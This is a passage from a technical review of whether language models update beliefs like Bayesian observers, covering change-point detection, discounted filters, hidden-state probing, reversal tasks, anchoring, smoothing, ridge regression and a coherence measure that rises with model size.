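With a noise variance of 10,000 and an expected drift of about 2 per step, the variance of the estimate eventually alternates between 202 before each observation and 198 after it. The gain is then 202 ÷ 10,202, or about 0.02, and each observation has about 0.98 times the weight of the one after it, a ratio called the discount factor. After 100 numbers from the new source, the old ones have 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13.3% of the weight, so the estimate is 0.133 × 300 + 0.867 × 700 = 647.

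The gain depends only on the variances, so this filter moves 2% of the way towards the next number whether that number is 310 or 700.

Change-point detection assumes long stable stretches with sudden jumps between them. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) showed how to do exact inference under this assumption as the data arrive. The observer tracks the run length, which is the time since the last jump. For each possible run length, it forecasts the next observation using only the data since that jump, and it averages these forecasts, weighted by the probability of each run length. A run length gains probability when its forecast matches the latest observation well. At each step, the current run may end, with a probability called the hazard rate.

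Suppose the hazard rate is 1 in 250 and a new centre could lie anywhere from 0 to 999. Before seeing the first number after the jump, the observer gives a new run a probability of 0.4%. If that number is 700, it is about 750 times as probable under a new run as under the old one, and the probability of a new run rises to 75%. A second 700 raises it above 99.9%. If the first number were 500 instead, the probability would rise only to 0.7%. This observer nearly ignores a moderate surprise but discards its old data after a large one.

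The table shows the average estimate of each observer after the jump.

| Observer | After 10 new numbers | After 100 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 304 | 336 | 392 |
| Kalman filter with discount factor 0.98 | 373 | 647 | 699 |
| Change-point detection | about 700 | about 700 | about 700 |

Observers that adapt quickly are less accurate when the source stays the same. After 1,000 numbers from one source, the stationary observer's typical error is about 3, while the Kalman filter's stays at about 10 however long the series runs. All three observers apply Bayes' rule correctly and differ only in their assumptions about change.

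### How Llama 3.2 responds to a jump

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave this series to Llama 3.2 1B, a small base model. The model has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could read its entire forecast for the next number. On a stable series, the forecast came to match the source after about 100 numbers.

After the jump from 300 to 700, the forecast's mean moved quickly to the new centre, while its spread widened and then returned to the correct value after about 300 tokens. Llama adapted much faster than a stationary observer that had to learn both the centre and the scatter. The researchers conclude that Llama does not behave like an ideal Bayesian observer under standard assumptions.

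When a language model outperforms a stationary Bayesian observer, that is evidence against the standard assumption of a fixed source, not against Bayes' rule. The stationary observer's prior excludes jumps, so no amount of data can make it expect one. Any observer that considers jumps possible can adapt faster, and the prompt did not indicate that the source was fixed.

The changing spread does not settle which prior fits better. An observer that has to learn the scatter mistakes a mixture of old and new numbers for one wide distribution:

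variance = 100² + 400² × (weight on old numbers) × (weight on new numbers)

For the stationary observer, the standard deviation is 152 after 100 new numbers and 196 after 300, and it is still rising. With a discount factor of 0.98, it peaks at 224 after 34 numbers and falls to 102 after 300. A fixed discount can therefore produce a spread that widens and then settles on about the timescale that Sarfati and colleagues observed. (If their 300 tokens include the commas between numbers, the spread settled after 150 numbers, which would fit a factor of about 0.96.)

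The same filter also makes the mean seem to settle before the spread. When the old numbers carry only 5% of the weight, the mean has reached 680 but the spread is still a third too wide. A change-point observer's forecast should also widen after a jump, because it then has few relevant data. Adams and MacKay saw this with measurements from a drilled well. Sarfati and colleagues fitted neither kind of observer to Llama's forecasts, so their experiment does not show which matches them better. Earlier work described such forecasts as kernel density estimation, a simpler way of smoothing the numbers seen so far.

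### The estimate inside the network

Sarfati and colleagues also looked for the estimate in Llama's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The activations traced a smooth curve when they varied the centre of the series from 300 to 700, and another when they varied the scatter. Linear classifiers identified which of nine centres a series had with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. After the jump, the activations moved from the region for 300 to the region for 700 through states that correspond to a wide forecast.

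The researchers then changed the activations directly. Moving them in a straight line halfway from the 300 region to the 700 region produced a forecast centred near 500 but much too wide. Moving them along the curve instead kept the spread close to 100. The curve therefore affects the forecast, and the network represents both the centre and spread of the numbers. A discounting observer would also need both quantities, so the geometry alone cannot show whether the network detects changes. Other base models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families had similar curves.

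### Discount factors fitted to language models

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, fitted the discounting account directly. Before each update, their filter raises the current belief to a power γ, the discount factor, and then renormalises it:

discounted belief ∝ (previous belief)^γ

With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With a smaller γ, the old belief becomes flatter and new evidence moves it further. For a die and a uniform prior, discounting means multiplying all earlier counts by γ before adding the new roll. At γ = 0.9, a roll from ten steps ago counts 0.35 times as much as a new one, and the total weight of all rolls never exceeds ten.

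The researchers tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. In one task, a six-sided die favoured one face for the first 50 of 100 rolls and a different face for the last 50. In the other, the mean of a Gaussian source with variance 1 changed from 2 to −2 at the same point. At each step, the researchers read the model's probabilities for the next outcome. They chose the γ that minimised the total KL divergence between the model's forecasts and the filter's.

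The best discount factor was below 1 for every model on both tasks, and it was lower for the instruction-tuned models than for the base models. Zhang, Yang and Wang also divided the error into the distance between the model and its best-fitting filter and the distance between that filter and the true source. The first part was typically less than 13% of the total. They conclude that the models are competent discounted updaters whose errors come mostly from miscalibrated priors and the discounting itself.

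The 13% figure makes the models look better than they are, because the share is small whenever the filter itself is far from the truth. Just after the switch, any filter that still gives weight to the old face forecasts badly, which makes the total large. If the filter were 0.87 bits from the truth on average and the model 0.13 bits from the filter, the share would be 13%. But 0.13 bits is several times the 0.02 bits that separated Qwen2.5-7B from the exact Bayesian forecast in Chlon and colleagues' test with two symbols.

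A discount factor below 1 is also not evidence of a fixed rate of forgetting. A change-point observer would forget the first 50 rolls soon after the switch, so a discounted filter fitted to its forecasts would also need a γ below 1. On a series without a switch, the fitted γ would stay the same for a fixed discounter but would be close to 1 for an observer that assigns jumps a low probability. The researchers included a switch in both tasks and did not fit a change-point observer or a Kalman filter.

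Zhang, Yang and Wang contradict themselves about how attention relates to the quality of the model's updates. In their introduction, they call the quality of the updates "decoupled" from the size of the model's attention scores. In their results, they call attention a "primary modulator" of how well the model updates, and they report a correlation of −0.85 between the attention that Llama-3.1-8B gave to past rolls and its distance from the best filter. The correlation is weak evidence that attention affects the updates, since both quantities could change simply because the prompt gets longer.

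The model's final activations also formed two clusters, which matched the periods before and after the switch almost perfectly. Such clusters would likely form even if the model did not detect the change, because the recent rolls differ between the two periods.

### Learning how often to expect a switch

A Bayesian observer can also learn how often the source changes. If jumps turn out to be frequent, it should raise its estimate of the hazard rate and react sooner to the next jump. A filter that discounts old data at a fixed rate would respond to the tenth jump exactly as it did to the second.

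Sarfati and colleagues tested this with ten blocks of 1,000 numbers that alternated between centres of 300 and 700. Llama 3.2 1B adapted faster as the switches continued, and its activations took a more direct path between the two regions in later switches. This is the clearest evidence so far against a fixed discount, though it comes from one small model and the researchers call it early.

It is less clear what the model learned. It may have raised its estimate of how often jumps occur, or it may have detected that the same two centres kept returning. Adams and MacKay's observer cannot detect returning centres, because it assumes that each new run is unrelated to earlier ones. The model might also have copied what followed earlier jumps in the prompt, without estimating how often they occur. A series that jumped to a new centre each time would help distinguish these explanations.

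Small networks trained to predict changing data do learn precise expectations about change. Genewein and colleagues, whose LSTM matched the optimal predictor for coins with a bias that jumps, trained several kinds of network on different patterns of jumps. When all segments had the same length, the networks learned to anticipate each jump and predicted as well as an algorithm that was given the jump times. When networks trained on one irregular pattern were tested on another, they predicted about as well as an exact Bayesian algorithm that assumed the training pattern. The networks had therefore learned a specific prior about jumps rather than a general rule of favouring recent data.

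In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared small transformers with a Bayesian change-point observer, a comparison that is missing for pretrained language models. They trained transformers like GPT-2 on sequences of 30 input-output pairs. A linear rule linked inputs to outputs, and a different rule replaced it somewhere between the 10th and 20th pair. The transformers closely matched the exact Bayesian solution, which averages the forecasts for all possible change points, weighted by how probable each one is. They also matched it closely in a harder task, where each sequence was the path of a moving system whose dynamics changed once.

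In the first task, networks without advance information about when the change would occur were less accurate even before it, because their predictions had to allow for it. At the change, their error jumped to almost ten times the baseline, and they needed several more pairs to recover.

Dudley and colleagues also tried a version in which the new rule was nearly the old one with its signs reversed. A network given the time of the change in advance used the old data in reverse, as a Bayesian observer who knew the relation would, instead of discarding them. Even the best discount factor would waste useful evidence in such a case, because discounting can only weaken old data, not reinterpret them.

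No published study appears to have compared a pretrained language model with a change-point observer. Results from small networks show that a transformer can learn to act like such an observer when its training rewards this, but they don't establish whether ordinary text provides enough of the right kind of changes.

### Tracking a state that keeps changing

The closest test of pretrained models uses hidden Markov models, for which researchers can compute the correct belief about the unseen state exactly. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, found that language models could use the prompt alone to predict sequences generated by hidden Markov models with close to the theoretically optimal accuracy.

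In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended this to six open models from the Qwen 3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families. Each prompt contained 20,000 tokens from one of 40 processes, and the models had to learn the process while tracking its state. The models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off.

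The researchers compared the models' final accuracy with that of predictors that see only the last few tokens. In each of the four families of processes, Qwen3.5-9B typically did as well as a predictor that sees the last three to five tokens, and its best result matched a predictor that sees the last 11. Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest model, did no better than a one-token predictor on 10 of 20 processes in two of the families. The researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well, so these results do not show how well models predict hidden Markov data in general.

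A model can predict well from a short memory, without any belief about the hidden state, so Balcells and colleagues tested whether the activations contained such a belief. A linear readout recovered it with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect, while readouts trained on shuffled beliefs failed. Replacing the relevant part of the activations with an unrelated belief made the forecasts much worse, which indicates that the model uses this part to make them.

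For most combinations of model and process, forecasts read from intermediate layers were more accurate than the model's output. The networks thus contain a better estimate of the changing state than their output reflects. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about which algorithm produces such predictions.

These models had thousands of tokens from which to learn how the state changes. When a user's circumstances change once in a conversation, a model has far less to learn from, and the change follows no pattern already shown in the prompt.

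### Choices after rewards change

Reversal tasks are closer to that situation. A player repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which pays off more often, and the odds later swap without notice. In *Reflection-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models on this task, including o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The options paid off with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which swapped after 20 trials. The lowest-scoring models kept choosing the old option after the swap. Most of the others followed a win-stay, lose-switch rule, repeating a choice after a reward and changing it after a failure.

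Win-stay, lose-switch adapts quickly to a reversal, but it also abandons the better option after every unlucky trial. It picks that option only 80% of the time, while a Bayesian observer who considers reversals rare would soon pick it almost always. The benchmark scores a model by comparing how often it chose each option over five trials with how often that option gives a reward. In a stable period, the average error is 0.13 for win-stay, lose-switch and 0.20 for a player who always picks the better option. The simple rule therefore scores higher, so a good score is not evidence of Bayesian updating.

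Another task tested whether the models could learn a pattern of changes. One option always gave a reward and the other never did, and they swapped every two trials. Win-stay, lose-switch wins only half the time here, because each swap comes right after the player has found the rewarded option. A player who learns the pattern can win every time. None of the 16 models learned it in 20 two-trial blocks, although Genewein and colleagues' small networks learned regular switches perfectly during training. Llama's faster adaptation in the number series came after thousands of observations, whereas these models had only 40 trials.

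Results on card sorting are mixed. The task is to match cards by shape, colour or number, and the rule changes without notice. Li and colleagues found that the models' average accuracy fell from 80% under the first rule, shape, to 44% and 26% under the next two. It returned to 76% when shape became the rule again, because many models had kept sorting by shape. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that the models it tested, including a Gemini model, typically responded more strongly than people to both positive and negative feedback, and so adapted faster.

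Even a model trained on human choices can fail to adjust when the payoffs of two options reverse. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, including a task with repeated reversals. In the test, the better option paid off with probability 0.8 for 50 trials and then became the worse one. Centaur's preference shifted only weakly on average, and in some runs it did not shift at all.

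A player can update well and still choose poorly, because it learns only about the options it tries. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave people and models four options whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. Under a Kalman filter, uncertainty about an option's payoff grows with every round it goes untried, which is a reason to check it again. People did this, and their earnings came closest to what they would have earned by always choosing the best option. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 tended to avoid uncertain options, even when the prompt encouraged them to think aloud. More reasoning did not produce effective exploration in o3-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

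The researchers assumed that every player learned by a Kalman filter, and they estimated only how each player chose among the options. Their results therefore cannot show whether the models estimated the payoffs badly or estimated them well but failed to look for new evidence. Asking the models to forecast every option's payoff in each round would distinguish between these explanations.

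## Simpler procedures that can look Bayesian

A model's estimates can shift as Bayes' rule requires even if the model doesn't weigh uncertainty. Four simpler procedures could produce such estimates: anchoring on numbers in the prompt, smoothing over past examples, running a standard regression method, and imitating human judgments. Some of these conflict with Bayes' rule, and others are ways of computing the Bayesian answer.

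### Anchoring on nearby numbers

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift towards a number seen earlier, even an irrelevant one. In the psychophysics BayesBench, a model that anchored on all earlier trials would show regression to the mean, and one that anchored on the most recent ones would resemble a Kalman filter.

Language models do anchor. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put 100 factual questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each question had nine numerical options and followed a sentence that mentioned a slot machine and a low or high number. Every model's average answer moved towards that number, by 11% to 20% of the range of options for the two Qwen models and 2% to 6% for the two Llama models. A Bayesian observer would have ignored the slot machine. Valencia-Clavijo (2025),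 in *Anchors in the Machine*, also found mostly positive anchoring effects in six open models, with large differences between them.

A fixed pull towards the anchor cannot explain why a model relies more on its prior when an image is blurred. But the pull seems to depend on confidence. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models with low confidence are easy to anchor even when they are accurate, and that confident models can be hard to anchor even when they are wrong. *AMEL* (2026) reports that one-sided earlier messages in a conversation biased a model's next judgment more when the model was uncertain (a correlation of 0.47). If blur lowers a model's confidence, it should also strengthen anchoring, and the model would then pass the blur tests in the Bayesian Consistency Score.

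Even this flexible kind of anchoring differs from Bayes' rule, because a Bayesian observer takes into account whether a number is informative. In *AMEL*, the bias did not grow as the context got longer, although more messages would normally have a larger effect on an observer that treated them as evidence. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) tested four ways of wording an anchor on three small models that accept images. No wording removed the effect, but its size varied with the wording, so the models were somewhat sensitive to why the number was there. With one wording, Qwen3-VL-4B copied an anchor of 8 rather than averaging it with another estimate.

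*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several studies have found that language models compress their scores towards the centre of the scale. This related tendency requires no anchor, but it also looks like regression to the mean if the stimuli are centred on the middle of the scale.

### Smoothing over past examples

Kernel density estimation forecasts the next number by placing a small bump on each number seen so far and averaging the bumps, with no hypothesis about the source. In *Density estimation with LLMs*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2, Gemma and Mistral models up to 200 two-digit numbers from an unknown distribution and recorded their forecasts for the next one. Bumps with an adjustable width and shape closely reproduced the forecasts of Llama-2 13B. These bumps narrowed much faster than in the textbook method, which shrinks them by a factor of about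 2.9 between the first number and the 200th.

The researchers emphasise that their smoothing model has just two parameters, but they refitted both at every sequence length, which makes the model much more flexible than if they had fitted them once. It could still have failed, because the same procedure could not accurately reproduce a Bayesian histogram. The histogram divides the scale into 100 bins and starts with one imaginary observation in each. After 50 real observations, the imaginary ones still carry two thirds of the weight, and the histogram was the slowest of the methods to approach the true distribution.

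The comparison is evidence against only one prior, under which neighbouring histogram bins are unrelated, so seeing a 50 does not make a 51 more probable. Few people would choose this prior for numbers. A Bayesian observer that expected smooth distributions would also spread probability to nearby values.

Smoothing can even give the Bayesian answer exactly. Suppose an observer remembers the true positions of many earlier marks, x₁ to xₙ, and now makes a noisy measurement m. It averages the remembered positions, giving more weight to those near m:

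estimate = Σ K(m − xᵢ) xᵢ ÷ Σ K(m − xᵢ)

If the bump K has the same shape as the measurement noise, K(m − xᵢ) is the likelihood of measuring m when the mark is at xᵢ. The remembered positions take the place of the prior, and the estimate approaches the posterior mean as their number grows.

For example, earlier marks might be spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, with measurement errors equally likely to take any value from -0.2 to 0.2. For a measurement of 0.8, both the smoother and the Bayesian observer average the positions from 0.6 to 0.8 and answer 0.7. If blur doubles the maximum error to 0.4, the Bayesian observer averages from 0.4 to 0.8 and answers 0.6. A smoother with a fixed width still answers 0.7. If the smoother instead widens its bump to match the noise, it is doing Bayesian estimation.

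### Regression methods inside the network

Third, transformers may learn to run a standard fitting procedure on the examples in the prompt. The clearest case is ridge regression, which fits a line while penalising large coefficients. It gives the same answer as a Bayesian method, although it was not designed as one.

Take a line through the origin, y = bx + noise, where the noise has variance σ² and the prior for the slope b is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ². By Bayes' rule, minus the logarithm of the posterior is

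Σ(y − bx)² ÷ 2σ² + b² ÷ 2τ² + constant

Multiplying by 2σ² does not change which slope minimises this expression. Apart from the constant, it becomes

Σ(y − bx)² + λb², with λ = σ² ÷ τ²

This is the quantity that ridge regression minimises with a penalty of λ. The minimum is at

b = Σxy ÷ (Σx² + λ)

The slope that minimises this quantity is the peak of the posterior. Because the posterior is Gaussian, its peak is also its mean, so the ridge estimate equals the posterior mean. The same derivation works for any number of coefficients.

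With a single example at x = 1, the estimate is y ÷ (1 + λ). This is the precision-weighted average with a prior mean of 0 and a prior weight of λ ÷ (1 + λ). In the earlier example of a blurred mark, λ rose from 1 to 4, so the prior weight rose from 0.5 to 0.8.

Gradient descent, which improves an estimate step by step, can also give this answer. If it starts at 0 and stops after one step that goes halfway to y, it returns 0.5y. Someone who sees only this output cannot tell whether the network weighed two precisions, solved a penalised regression or stopped an optimiser early.

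*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* proved that transformers can carry out steps of either method. As described earlier, its trained networks matched the Bayes-optimal ridge penalty when the data were noisy. Its experiments without noise are more revealing because the correct penalty is practically zero. Networks with eight or more layers matched the correct solution. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression with a positive penalty. They pulled their estimates towards zero with no noise to justify it, so limited computation can produce something that looks like a prior. A one-layer network was closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor.

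Looking inside the networks did not settle which method they used. The researchers could decode Σxy from about the seventh layer and the fitted coefficients from about the twelfth. But ridge regression, gradient descent and a direct Bayesian calculation all use Σxy, so finding it does not distinguish between them.

### Imitating human estimates and advice

Human text contains many estimates that regress towards the mean and much advice to distrust noisy data. A model trained to reproduce such text could behave like a Bayesian observer without estimating any uncertainty itself. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) formalises part of this idea by treating a model's answer as the average of the human answers to the same question in its training data. Under this assumption, as the data grow, the model's answers approach the true human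 averages, and the differences between its answers across experimental conditions approach the human differences. If people rely more on their expectations in the noisy condition, the model's answers will show the same pattern.

The proof applies to questions that many people in the training data have answered. It does not explain a correct shift on a new kind of stimulus, such as a line made of keyboard characters, unless the model also generalises from similar cases. Imitated advice should have the most effect when the prompt mentions noise, so it accounts well for the verbal steering in the psychophysics BayesBench, but less well for the shifts that GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick made when the researchers changed only the images or the length of the record.

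Shared errors are better evidence of imitation than shared successes. Ku and colleagues report that language models, like people, are more likely to label an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. However, a model and a person can make the same error because they face the same problem. One explanation of this kind is that both estimate probabilities from a few simulated samples. Models also don't simply reproduce average human behaviour. When researchers asked them to predict people's choices between gambles, the predicted choices were much more rational than the actual ones.

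### Task diversity and the choice of prior

Ridge regression is Bayesian only for an observer with a Gaussian prior, which may not be the prior in the training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used this difference to find out which prior transformers learn. Their problems had eight coefficients and up to 16 examples. They drew a fixed number of coefficient sets, or "tasks", from a Gaussian and generated all the training sequences from these tasks.

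They compared the transformers with two Bayesian observers. The memorising observer considers only the tasks used in training. The generalising observer has the full Gaussian prior, so it performs ridge regression. If training included only lines with slopes of 0 and 1, and a new line has a slope of 0.7, the memorising observer becomes more certain that the slope is 1 as it sees more points, while the generalising observer's estimate approaches 0.7.

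The memorising observer has the lowest possible training loss, so by the log-loss argument, a transformer should imitate it. Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks did imitate it, and they performed badly on new tasks. Those trained on more tasks began to depart from it and did better on new ones. Training on more sequences per task moved transformers towards the memorising observer below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and towards ridge regression above it, even though ridge regression has a higher training loss. The threshold roughly doubled whenever the number of coefficients doubled, even though the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

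Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, meaning that it does not follow from the training prior. By the ridge derivation, it is still the posterior mean under a broader prior. The result therefore undermines the claim that training leads to the optimum for the training data, but not the claim that the network estimates as a Bayesian observer would.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain why a network would settle for a higher loss. They describe training itself as a Bayesian choice between the two strategies:

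log odds of memorising = evidence from its lower loss − penalty for its greater complexity

The evidence grows with the amount of training, though less than proportionally. The penalty grows with the number of tasks, because the memorising strategy has to store them all. The researchers estimated each strategy's complexity by how far its code and data could be compressed.

Suppose the penalty is 10 and the evidence grows with the square root of the number of training steps, starting from 5. The log odds of memorising are then 5 − 10 = −5, which gives it a weight of 0.7%. After four times as many steps, the evidence is 10 and the weight is 50%. After 16 times as many steps, the evidence is 20 and the network memorises almost completely. This explains transient generalisation, in which a network first learns to handle new tasks and later loses the ability. With more tasks, the switch to memorising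 comes much later, so a network may still be generalising when training ends.

With three fitted parameters, this account predicted the outputs of small transformers very well, including under conditions not used for the fit. In regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average. It also led Wurgaft and colleagues to dispute an earlier finding by Raventós and colleagues that networks trained on many tasks move only towards ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks still drifted slowly towards memorising.

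Work from 2026 suggests that both can happen. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes and found signs of two thresholds. Below the first, the networks memorised. Between the two, they generalised first and memorised later. Above the second, they appeared to generalise indefinitely, apparently because they could no longer store the processes reliably. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Learning each hidden topic in a collection of documents takes more data as the number of topics grows, but learning the general solution does not. With enough topics, the general solution therefore comes first and lasts longer.

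Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, rather than whether it is. Their successful predictions show that this view can be tested. But both strategies they compare are Bayesian observers, so a good fit shows which prior a network uses but is little evidence for or against rivals such as anchoring. The results are also hard to apply to language models, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a corpus of ordinary text.

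### What is computed and how

One reply to all of these accounts is that "Bayesian" describes what a system computes, not how it does so. Ku and colleagues base their version of this reply on three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level covers the problem and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level covers the steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. Bayes' rule belongs to the computational level. Ridge regression, gradient descent and kernel smoothing belong to the algorithmic level, so they can be ways of being Bayesian rather than alternatives to it.

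Gibson and colleagues studied networks that made near-optimal forecasts for new processes by finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averaging what had followed them. They used a simplified model to show that a different circuit, which compresses the whole sequence into a summary and decodes it, could in principle forecast equally well. One can judge whether the forecasts are Bayesian without knowing which circuit produced them.

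This reply works when two procedures give the same answers in every relevant condition. It works for ridge regression if the penalty changes with the noise level, and for smoothing if the width does. It fails for a fixed penalty or width, which matches the Bayesian answer at only one noise level. It also fails for a model that changes its estimate because of a slot machine. It works partly for imitation, which gives Bayesian answers only where the imitated people or advice did.

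Two observers can make the same average forecast even when their beliefs differ. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes two observers who have seen one example that fixes the sum of two coefficients at about 1. The first thinks the coefficients are probably similar, and the second thinks one of them is probably zero. On average, both expect each coefficient to be 0.5. Both also give an average forecast of 0 for the difference between the coefficients, but the first observer's forecast has a single peak at 0 and the second's has a peak on either side of 0.

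To recover the full belief, the researchers had a trained network continue a sequence many times and looked at how the completed sequences varied. When a small network was given 5 heads in 32 flips, the frequencies of heads across the completed sequences closely followed the correct posterior for the coin's bias. Continuations from an empty prompt recovered the prior. The method assumes that the network's continuations are exchangeable, or that they satisfy a similar condition for sequences in which each symbol depends on the last. Pretrained language models violated exchangeability in the tests described earlier, so the method cannot be applied to them directly.

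### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The accounts make different predictions when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Bayesian observer | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Present the same number as random or as reliable | Only the reliable number moves the estimate | Anchoring: both move it |
| Increase the noise but keep the numbers in the prompt the same | The prior weight rises by a calculable amount | Fixed penalty or smoothing width: no change |
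| Move the range of stimuli away from the middle of the scale | Estimates move towards the new range | Avoidance of extremes: estimates move towards the middle of the scale |
| Draw earlier values from two separate clusters | The estimate moves towards the nearer cluster | Ridge regression or anchoring on the average: it moves towards the gap |
| Use a task in which people typically violate Bayes' rule | No violation | Imitation: the human error |

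*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) contains a design for the first test. Models see numbers that are 1.5 times too high or too low, described either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a reliable source. If the true value is 100 and a model answers 110 after the high number and 90 after the low one, the gap between its answers is about a quarter of the gap between the numbers, on a logarithmic scale. The design subtracts this fraction for random numbers from the fraction for reliable ones. The difference is zero for a model that anchors equally on any number it sees. A Bayesian observer would have a positive difference and, more importantly, a fraction of zero for the random numbers.

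The test with two clusters can distinguish a Bayesian observer from a rule that pulls every estimate towards the overall average, because the two move the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose earlier marks were all very close to either 0.2 or 0.8, with an overall average of 0.5, and a new measurement of 0.65 has a standard deviation of 0.1. The measurement is about 8,000 times as probable if the mark is near 0.8 as if it is near 0.2, so a Bayesian observer answers about 0.8. The averaging rule gives an answer below 0.65. Smoothing with the right width gives the same answer as the Bayesian observer, so this test cannot separate those two.

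Predictions are most convincing when researchers calculate the size of the effect in advance. Feder and Urbanke did this for transformers trained on sources with two independent parts that never changed. They calculated that changing both parts in the middle of a sequence should require an extra 0.345 bits, twice as many as changing one, and measured 0.350. A model that only loosely resembled Bayes' rule would be unlikely to match the calculation so closely.

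Changing a network's internal activity could distinguish between explanations that predict the same answers. Owusu and colleagues traced the effect of an irrelevant number to particular pathways between components of their models. Researchers could look for similar pathways in a model that accepts images, block them and then blur an input image. If the prior weight no longer rose, anchoring would be the likely cause of the original shift. If it still rose by the right amount, the model would have to be adjusting for the noise in some other way.

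## Does consistency grow with model size and capability?

If next-word prediction rewards Bayesian forecasts, models that predict text better should also follow Bayes' rule more closely. In Ma and colleagues' estimation tasks, the evidence for Bayesian behaviour was generally stronger in more accurate models. Imran and colleagues tested the idea directly in base models of different sizes, using a measure of coherence.

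### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

The BCC compares two updates, both calculated from a model's own probabilities. For two possible answers, c₁ and c₂, and a piece of evidence, x:

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) ÷ P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) ÷ P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) ÷ P(c₂)]

BCC = correlation between expected and observed updates over all cases

Bayes' rule requires the two updates to be equal. Comparing answers in pairs means we don't need a complete list of answers whose probabilities add up to one.

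Suppose that after "My favourite author is", a model gives "Jane Austen" half the probability of "William Shakespeare", but twice the probability if the text has already mentioned a preference for social observers. The odds have changed by a factor of 4, so the observed update is log 4, or 1.39. Suppose the model also gives the words "social observers" eight times as much probability when the text has named Austen as when it has named Shakespeare. The expected update is log 8, or 2.08. The observed update is in the right direction, but only two thirds as large as the model's own probabilities imply.

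Imran and colleagues chose ten categories, such as novelists, and had GPT-4o write the material for each. Each category had at least five possible answers, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations. Some of the evidence favoured one answer, some several and some none. All answers in a category were meant to have the same number of tokens, because longer strings tend to get lower probabilities. The researchers calculated the probability of an answer or a piece of evidence by multiplying its token probabilities, and they obtained the prior, likelihood and posterior in separate runs. The design gave 6,460 cases per model.

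### The trend in five families

Across all models, the correlation between the BCC and the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. The table compares a small and a large model from each family. The slope is for observed updates against expected updates.

| Family | Parameters, billions | BCC | Slope | BCC gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 0.11 |
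| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 0.10 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 0.11 |

The gain per tenfold increase in size is almost the same in every family, so the overall correlation is unlikely to come only from differences between families. At 0.11 per tenfold increase, a Qwen 2.5 model would pass the maximum BCC of 1 at about 3 trillion parameters, so the trend must flatten before then. The data stop at 15 billion parameters and can't show where this happens.

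Models of similar size can also differ. The small Llama scores nearly as high as a Pythia model with ten times as many parameters. Meta trained the Llama more recently and on much more text, but neither advantage guarantees a higher score. The small Falcon 3 model scores no higher than a GPT-2 model of the same size that is five years older.

### Updates that are too small

The slopes in the table show a shortfall in updating that the BCC does not measure. The 8-billion-parameter Llama has a slope of 0.457, so evidence that should multiply its odds by 7.4 multiplies them by only about 2.5. Starting from even odds, it would move to 71% instead of 88%. The slope increased with model size less reliably than the BCC did. In GPT-2, the larger model had a higher BCC but a lower slope.

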